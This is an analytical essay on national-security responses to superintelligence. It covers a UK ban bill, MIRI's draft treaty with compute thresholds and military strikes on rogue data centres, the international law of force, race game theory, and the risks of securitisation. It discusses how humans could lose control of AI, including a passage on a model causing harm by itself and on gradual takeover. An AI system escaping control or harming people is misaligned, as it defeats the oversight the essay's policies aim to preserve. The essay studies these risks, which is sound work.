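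The Home Secretary could also order a developer to stop work for up to six months at a time without alleging that it had broken any rule. Officials would have to plan a response to superintelligence at home or abroad, including a role for the armed forces, and rehearse it every six months.

Some features of the draft look less like terrorism law. Whistleblowers could get immunity, and developers who reported their own accidents would get some protection from prosecution. The draft also binds the Crown, so the government could not build superintelligence either, whereas American atomic law reserved nuclear weapons for the state.

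### A security threat without a ban

Sobel has used the language of national security from the start. When he proposed an AI "kill switch" in an earlier amendment, he said that superintelligence beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. He wrote in PoliticsHome that he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians in recognising superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. One advocate of formally recognising this threat, quoted by Ahmed (2026), also wanted heavy investment in British AI.

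On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to support the bill. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reports that they came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They wanted him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to unite willing countries against what they called a "national and international security threat". A guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI also recommends a ban in Britain first, then a coalition.

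The government refused to back the bill, saying it was not the right approach, but it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Burnham acknowledged that AI carried risks. Darren Jones, a former minister, took a middle position and called for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence". Ministers had accepted part of the campaigners' description of the danger but not the exceptional measure the campaigners wanted in response.

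The second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, was due on 13 November but probably did not lead to a debate. Six days later, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake opened a debate on regulating advanced AI. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called it the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake also wanted binding rules and an international agreement, but such a debate does not change the law.

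Once time for private members' bills runs out, a single call of "Object" can stop a bill like Sobel's from going forward without a debate, and no vote is needed. A 2025 transcript published by Westminster Brief shows MPs objecting to bills on animal shelters, pet microchips and immigration, one after another.

### From an air strike to a treaty

A ban in one country does not bind laboratories abroad. For this reason, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called in Time magazine in March 2023 for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, then lower the cap as training methods improved.

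Yudkowsky thought that if a country outside the agreement built a large GPU cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. He was asking states to enforce a common rule. Unlike a state that sabotages a rival without a treaty, the states launching the strikes would have given up large training runs themselves.

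Yudkowsky's argument depends on his confidence that if anyone builds superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. If he is right, a war that killed millions would be better, because it would leave survivors. But a leader who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent, and the chance that a strike would start a nuclear war at 10 per cent, would have no reason to agree with him.

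In November 2025, MIRI researchers drafted a treaty for such a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think a third country might catch up within a couple of years.

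The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations in a run:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval, and coalition officials monitor the run.
- Below 10^22, anybody may train a model without asking.

A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would pass the upper limit in less than six hours. The draft would therefore stop frontier development as it exists today while letting people keep using old models.

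Anyone who owned chips with more total computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need regular physical access to the chips to check that their owners were running existing models and not training new ones. Scher and colleagues eventually want tamper-resistant chips that automatically report how they are being used.

Article XII, "Protective Actions", lets members use cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy hardware and buildings by military force when they have credible evidence that a state or group is trying to build superintelligence despite the ban. Except in an emergency, they must first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The force must be proportionate and must end when the threat does, and members may not use it to take territory or change a government. The attacker must explain publicly what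 it is targeting and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to treat such an attack as aggression or retaliate against it.

That last promise is both the cleverest and the weakest part of the article. It might keep a member from overreacting when another member destroys a secret laboratory on its soil. But Article XII also covers non-members, which have promised nothing. The promise would come under the most strain if the target were in the United States or China, since the coalition could not survive a fight between its two leaders.

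Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the will to sign such an agreement. They also accept that it would mean giving up useful AI, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule.

### How would anyone find a small group?

Training a frontier AI model still takes thousands of scarce, expensive chips, so a large project is hard to hide. The coalition would track new chips from the few factories that make them. To find those already sold, police and intelligence agencies would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers.

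If the group were in a country willing to enforce the ban, stopping it would be ordinary police work. A supplier would report an odd order, an inspector would visit, officials would suspend the project, and the police would seize the machines and arrest the people who ran it. If the group rented its chips, the supplier could also cut off its access remotely. Foreign governments would get involved only if the host country couldn't or wouldn't act.

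A group with fewer than 16 chips would be very hard to detect. Sixteen H100s would cost about $500,000 at 2025 prices and draw roughly as much electricity as 15 to 20 American homes. At the speed assumed above, they would reach the 10^22 threshold in two weeks but need about four years to reach 10^24. Few groups could keep a secret for that long, and their model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished.

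More efficient training would undo that protection. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two thirds every year, then after four years the same 16 chips could produce in 18 days what once took them four years. The group would still exceed the 10^22 threshold, but only slightly, and nobody would be monitoring the chips it was allowed to keep at home.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better AI algorithms, and inspectors would interview researchers to check that they were obeying. This would extend enforcement from hardware to ideas. The "born secret" rule for atomic research had a similar aim, and a freelance writer and an amateur researcher between them defeated it in 1979.

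Open models are a more immediate problem, because they let a group skip most of the training. Scher and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Both exceed the draft's upper limit, and anyone can download them. Adapting such a model to a new purpose takes a small fraction of the original computation, and police who seize one copy cannot recall the others.

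A treaty could stop companies from publishing stronger models but could not withdraw the ones already published. Every new open release before the treaty took effect would therefore give an illegal project a more advanced starting point. To address this, the American bill covers systems that someone could "easily" modify into a superintelligence. That would discourage companies from publishing such systems, but it would not help the police find a person who already had the files.

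### When would force be legal?

International law makes it much easier to arrest AI developers than to bomb them. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. The two main exceptions are self-defence, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs", and force authorised by the Security Council.

Training a model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. They usually trace this test to a diplomatic letter from the 1840s in which Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, required a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A data centre that might produce something dangerous next year falls far short of that test. Israel justified its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor as preventing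 a future threat, but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

Supporters of Article XII would reply that there is no second chance with superintelligence, and that by the time an attack was imminent in Webster's sense, it might be too late to stop it. That is a serious argument for changing the law, but accepting it would let any state bomb a rival's computers based on its own forecast. An agreement among the coalition's members wouldn't be enough to make such attacks legal, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of states outside it, and under Article 103 of the Charter a member's duties to the UN override its duties under any other agreement. Members could try to consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, but lawyers would argue about whether they could later withdraw that consent.

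The legal status of cyberattacks is less clear. An operation that only slows a training run might break the rule against interfering in another state's affairs without counting as force. Destroying equipment is more serious, and legal experts convened by a NATO-backed centre agreed that Stuxnet, which did so, was a use of force.

The law would come closest to counter-terrorism if a small group defied the ban from abroad. The United States and several allies bombed Islamic State in Syria partly on the theory that a victim state may use force when the host government is "unwilling or unable" to stop attacks from its territory. Many states reject that theory. Even its supporters apply it only to groups that have attacked or are about to, so it wouldn't cover a small group of programmers who were only building a banned system.

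The Security Council has more freedom, because it can declare almost anything a threat to international peace, order sanctions and, if those fail, authorise force. After the Gulf War it required Iraq to let international inspectors supervise the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons, which is close to what Sanders and Casar want an American agency to do to superintelligence. The Council could act against a laboratory in a small country if its five permanent members agreed. But each of them has a veto, so the United States or China could block action against a laboratory that it wanted to keep on its own territory.

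### Resolution 1540

The Council could also order every state to make building superintelligence a crime. It did something like this in April 2004, a few months after the exposure of a black market through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Its Resolution 1540 requires all states to pass and enforce laws that stop private groups from making, acquiring, possessing or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also guard the materials, control exports and report to a committee.

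Resolution 1373 had treated terrorist funding the same way three years earlier. Some governments complained that fifteen states were writing laws for the whole world, but the Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously and has renewed the committee ever since. Enforcement has been patchy, partly because the resolution sets no penalties and poorer countries lack the staff to police their ports and laboratories.

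An AI version of Resolution 1540 would miss the largest projects if it kept the same scope, because the resolution deals with people who are "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". It would not cover a national laboratory or a company with a government licence. The United States and China could both vote for it and continue to race each other, while every country would have to imprison members of any private group that tried to join in. This is probably the easiest part of a global ban to agree on for that reason, and it is also the part closest to how governments treat terrorists.

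### When would states want to stop?

Whether a wider ban needed the threat of military force would depend on how much its members wanted to break it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to work out when a moratorium would be in a state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but in their model a moratorium is not always in a state's interest.

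Two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that ruins both, and pausing removes the risk. The choice then depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence and, above all, how bad they think a loss of control would be. Four situations can result:

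| Situation | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, because racing looks too dangerous whatever the other does |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it doesn't |
| Subversion | The leader pauses, but the state behind races to overtake it |
| Preemption | Both race, because each fears losing more than it fears catastrophe |

A simplified version of the game shows where the turning point comes from. Suppose the two states are level and the winner takes everything. A safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs C. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win later, which is worth 0.5. If one breaks the pause it is sure to get there first, with a 15 per cent risk of disaster, so it can expect

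0.85 − 0.15 × C

Cheating is the better choice as long as this is more than 0.5, which holds until C reaches about 2.3. If a government thinks losing control would be more than 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good, it does better to keep the pause, provided it trusts the other side to do the same. If losing the race were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, this threshold would fall to about 1.3. Roussel and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model, where a smaller prize for the winner makes a moratorium easier to sustain.

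The turning point in the simplified game depends heavily on the 15 per cent figure. They chose it after looking at surveys of AI researchers, in which the median forecast for human extinction is often around 5 per cent and the estimates for broader disasters are higher. With a risk of 5 per cent, the turning point rises from 2.3 to 9, so leaders who doubted the warnings would go on racing even if they accepted that a disaster would be several times worse than defeat.

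Roussel and colleagues argue that such doubts are fading, citing open letters by scientists and polls of the public. In one 2023 poll, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. This is weak evidence of what a president or a Politburo member believes, which matters because the model depends on leaders' beliefs.

Each of the four situations calls for a different kind of enforcement. In Safe Harmony, a ban needs hardly any. In Trust, inspectors may be enough, because each side mainly wants to know that the other has stopped. Article XII best fits Subversion, where a cautious leader faces a weaker state that hopes to overtake it unnoticed. In Preemption, both states want to cheat, so penalties have to deter them because fear of AI does not.

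In the simplified game, a state that puts C at 1 expects 0.7 from cheating and 0.5 from keeping its word. If the other members caught half of all secret projects and left those cheats with nothing, cheating would be worth only 0.35. That would be enough to hold the ban together, but only if states tempted to cheat believed that the others would carry out the punishment.

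## Is a security response inevitable, and would it make people safer?

Some writers think governments will eventually take control of AGI, whatever anyone advises. Others expect leaders to ignore the danger until it is too late. Whether a security response would help is a separate question, since governments often do things that are both predictable and harmful.

### Would governments leave AGI in private hands?

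Brian Tomasik, who writes about long-term risks, made an early case for a takeover in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). He thought that the armed forces of powerful countries would have to be very naive to leave AI research in private hands for ever. Sooner or later the American military would take the work away from companies such as Google, if it hadn't secretly overtaken them already. He saw three ways a private project might escape:

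- AI might improve so suddenly that officials had no time to react.
- The developers might stay hidden for long enough, though better surveillance makes this harder.
- They might move to a country that would leave them alone. Tomasik thought other governments might then stop them, much as they try to suppress terrorism abroad.

His comparison with terrorism therefore applies to developers who flee, while Google would merely lose its project.

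In a milder version of the argument, governments would not need to confiscate anything. Officials could start by visiting the leading laboratories and asking for regular updates, with export and secrecy laws as an unspoken threat. They could ask for more as the evidence of AGI's power grew. Once convinced of that power, a government would want to have AGI and keep it from others. The United States and China might work together to deny it to everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons.

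Officials have already recognised that AI is powerful, but they have not taken it over. Greg Brockman suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, and three months later OpenAI was still a private company selling the product. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the government blacklisted the company and bought from its competitors. Strong encryption is a precedent, since American officials understood its value and still lost control of it.

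The prediction is also hard to disprove, because its defenders can explain any year without a takeover by saying that officials haven't yet understood. A fairer test would be a company refusing to share a model that officials thought militarily decisive and that no competitor could match.

### Would leaders act on an obvious danger?

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, doubts that politicians respond even to excellent warnings. In his 2014 essay *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, an imaginary country called Nacirema invents a technology that could transform its economy, and uses an early version in a poor foreign country, killing a huge number of people. An authoritarian rival will obviously copy the technology, though experts expect this to take a decade or more. One of the inventors, a famous genius, proposes giving the rival an ultimatum to accept inspections or be destroyed. The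 politicians ignore him, and the rival succeeds in half the predicted time.

Gwern then reveals that Nacirema is America, the technology is nuclear fission and the genius is John von Neumann. He chose a case in which acting should have been easy, because everyone had seen the danger, the expert was credible, and nobody could build a bomb at home. If leaders failed to act then, he sees little reason to expect them to do better with AI.

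*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a forum post about nuclear deterrence, offers two explanations for this kind of neglect. Rare disasters get too little attention, even when they could be apocalyptic. Today's citizens and leaders enjoy most of the benefits of nuclear weapons, while later generations bear much of the risk.

But in the parable, everything short of the ultimatum counts as doing nothing, including the Atomic Energy Act, Baruch's plan for international control and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that only nine states have nuclear weapons, because the vast majority weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against building them.

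Several readers told Gwern that the politicians were right to reject von Neumann's plan. One argued that it would have required inspectors in every research institution, including those of allies, and a permanent willingness to destroy anyone who resisted. Gwern replied that controlling uranium ore, specialised equipment and a few kinds of expert would be enough. Another reader thought Stalin would have seen the inspections as spying and as the first of many demands, so he might have called the bluff. Gwern fairly warned against treating humanity's survival as proof that the politicians chose well, since nobody would be left to criticise a choice that led to extinction, but this doesn't show that the ultimatum would have been safer.

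Tomasik and Gwern could both be right. The United States eagerly took control of the bomb and then failed to prevent an arms race. A government could likewise seize AGI for its power and neglect its dangers, so a security response might not be a careful one.

### Can predicting a takeover help to cause it?

Anton Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, argued in March 2025 that people who call the securitisation of AI inevitable are helping to bring it about. By securitisation he meant moving decisions about AI from civilian and commercial hands to the national security establishment. In his account, influential people predict this shift, others rewrite their proposals to fit the prediction, and funding follows. Policy gradually changes before anyone has debated whether it should.

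Many of the people who predict a security response have something to gain from it. Leading developers could use close ties to the government to keep out start-ups. Defence companies want contracts, which tend to last. Safety campaigners may find that Republicans who dislike regulating a commercial product are more willing to make a military one reliable.

Leicht gave several reasons to doubt the prediction. Investors were already paying for AI research, and competition between American companies was driving it forward, so a government takeover would add little. Many of President Trump's supporters in the technology industry wanted the government to stay out and spend less. When Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion private plan for data centres, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses. China's leaders seemed to treat AI companies more like carmakers than weapons manufacturers.

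Leicht's commercial argument has held up well, since the leading companies are still in private hands. His view that progress in general-purpose AI had little military value looks much weaker after the Pentagon's dispute over Claude. He also accepted that an outside shock could remove the obstacles. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* makes a similar point about the September 2001 attacks, which changed leaders' security priorities regardless of their plans. The AI break-ins of 2026 were too mild to have that effect.

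It is difficult to tell whether the predictions changed policy, because AI also became more capable while people were making them. The action against Anthropic began with a contract dispute, so it gives Leicht's argument little support. Someone who profits from a prediction can still be right. But if the outcome depends even partly on what people expect, forecasters shouldn't call it inevitable.

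A government also has some choice about which parts of AI to treat as a security matter. Panellists whose views the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised wanted officials to focus on systems that can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes. A state could guard those systems closely and leave the rest to ordinary law. But customers pay for many of the same abilities, which is also a problem for the Sanders and Casar bill.

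Treating every advance as a military matter also assumes that better technology wins wars. The United States had far better technology than the Taliban and spent about $2.3 trillion on the war in Afghanistan, but it left in 2021 with the Taliban back in power. Most wars are limited because neither the public nor politicians will commit whatever victory requires. Military planners can reply that they have to prepare for the rare war in which a country's survival is at stake.

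### What could security agencies do that regulators can't?

Security agencies have powers that would be useful if AGI is as dangerous as its critics fear. They can trace hidden chips, intercept messages and arrest people before anything goes wrong. British MPs, by contrast, found that their government had no legal power to stop a dangerous AI project. Agencies that steal secrets also know how a foreign spy would try to steal a model's weights. If they kept the most dangerous models in a few well-guarded places, fewer careless or malicious people could misuse them.

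A government can pay for work that earns no revenue, such as long safety tests, and it has no need to launch a product before a competitor does. But it would become less patient if it thought a foreign government was about to overtake it.

But secrecy can hamper the government that imposes it, as it did American war planners in 1946. The case for involving security agencies is strongest for jobs only they can do, such as watching foreign projects and catching people who plan biological attacks.

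### How exceptional powers spread

Powers that governments introduce against terrorists often affect other people. Congress passed the Patriot Act in response to the attacks of September 2001. The law gave investigators across the United States a clear power to search a home and tell the owner later, and it did not limit that power to terrorism cases. In the 2013 financial year, investigators made 11,129 requests for such searches or for extra delay in telling the owner, according to federal court statistics. Only 51 of the requests concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs.

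In October 2008 Britain used its Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act to freeze the British assets of Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank. The Act also covered threats to the economy, and nobody accused the bank of terrorism. In 2013 British police used a counter-terrorism power to hold David Miranda at Heathrow airport for nearly nine hours. He was carrying files for his partner, a journalist, that came from the American whistleblower Edward Snowden. The Court of Appeal later ruled that the police had acted lawfully but that the power lacked proper safeguards for journalists.

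An AGI law with similar powers could apply to a reporter who receives a laboratory's leaked safety tests. That would make people less safe if the tests showed that a model was out of control. Leicht adds that officials can dismiss outside experts by saying those experts haven't seen the secret evidence, and can keep decisions about risk away from voters.

He also goes too far in calling securitisation irreversible. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, and the Clinton administration gave up most encryption controls. In 2012 the UK Parliament repealed a police power to search people in designated areas without suspicion, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it. But these reversals took between eight and fifty years, and AI could change a great deal in eight years.

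### Hidden research and frightened rivals

A crackdown might also push research into secrecy. Developers could move abroad or split their work between companies, and safety researchers might stop publishing for fear of prosecution. Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in secret after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, though a large AGI project would be hard to hide because it needs so many chips.

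Foreign governments may see defensive security measures as a threat. If the United States put soldiers around its AI laboratories to stop thieves, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that it was preparing to dominate China. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* cites the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima, which drove the Soviet Union to build its own bomb. The Soviets had started a small programme during the war, but it became urgent only after Hiroshima.

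Fear of AGI can be a reason to build it. According to Tomasik's essay, the philosopher David Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the government might try to prevent advanced AI because of its risks. They agreed that it would not, since doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes a security policy that threatens rivals less. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no country suddenly gains total power over the others. In the meantime, he worries more about separate disasters, such as a criminal making a pathogen or a model causing harm by itself, which the United States and China cannot prevent by attacking each other's data centres. He wants both countries to promise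 not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign AI closely, keep up with foreign progress, and prepare power grids, hospitals and the public for attacks and accidents.

Mazarr's plan would give intelligence agencies a lot of work, but most of the effort would go toward protecting possible victims, as Britain's did after the break-ins. The plan's main weakness is that it assumes gradual progress. If leaders came to expect superintelligence within months, a promise not to attack would reassure nobody. Mazarr accepts that such beliefs could tempt them to act, but he thinks neither government holds them so far.

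Whether a security response would make people safer also depends on which people are counted. In *The Strategist's Dilemma* (2026), Beba Cibralic describes a conflict between leaders' special duty to protect their own citizens and their duty to avoid doing grave harm to anyone else. Cibralic concludes that leaders should first rule out strategies that risk an irreversible catastrophe, and favour their own country only when choosing among those that remain. By that standard, a government could not justify a reckless race on the grounds that its own citizens would benefit most from winning.

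### What should anyone tell the leaders?

Persuading governments to take AGI seriously could make war more likely. Using a framework for preventive war, Burdette and Demelash found that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls this a trap in *Import AI 430* (2025). He asks whether it is better to inform policymakers thoroughly or mostly keep quiet and hope that powerful AI turns out to be stabilising.

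Tomasik had considered the same question in 2013, after a friend warned him that talking about an AI arms race might start one sooner. He decided the risk was small because the basic idea already appeared in popular films, governments can't design inspections for a technology they don't understand, and leaders with decades to spare would be more likely to negotiate than to panic. Leaders no longer have much reason to think they have decades. Silence is no longer possible either, because the heads of the largest AI companies now warn about their own products in public.

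What the leaders hear about AGI therefore matters more than whether they hear about it. They could believe that it is powerful without believing that it is dangerous to its owner, and the two beliefs lead to different policies:

| What leaders believe about AGI | Their own project | A rival's project |
|---|---|---|
| Useful but not decisive | Leave it to companies | Compete with it |
| Decisive, and its owner can control it | Race | Sabotage looks tempting |
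| Decisive, and nobody can control it | Stop | Stop it by agreement if possible, perhaps by force if not |

A warning that is mostly about military power and barely covers loss of control encourages the second set of policies. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise split in roughly this way over how to treat China.

A government that believes AGI is dangerous might still attack a rival's project, since an uncontrollable system would threaten everyone. But if it has stopped its own project, it can offer to keep it stopped in exchange for the rival doing the same before it resorts to force. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over an unclear danger.

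### A search for common ground

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (March 2026), Predd, Baker and colleagues tried to move the debate beyond whether to speed up or slow down. They think humanity needs two things to benefit from AI, each of which depends on the other: people must be able to live alongside AI and still make meaningful decisions of their own, and the competing powers must keep the world stable enough for anyone to arrange that.

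Yuan Luming's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026) introduced the paper by Predd and colleagues to Chinese readers for a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. Yuan describes one camp that insists on rapid progress and another that sees AI as a threat to human existence. Predd and colleagues offer both camps a common aim, which is to preserve people's ability to direct their own future and keep their options open. Yuan was most struck by their claim that Washington and Beijing, though rivals, both want to avoid losing the ability to decide their own course.

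That is a real common interest, but it could also justify an attack. A Chinese leader who thought an American superintelligence would end China's self-determination could cite the same principle to justify sabotaging it. Even with a statement of shared aims, the two governments would still have to agree on which projects pose that threat and how to check.

The aim also covers a danger that security agencies are badly placed to fight. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the paper, explained in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that people might lose control without any dramatic moment. AI would make decisions easier, and the loss might feel like a relief, until AI had shaped every option people could choose from. Police and soldiers need someone to arrest or something to attack, but in Boudreaux's account people hand over their decisions willingly and gradually.
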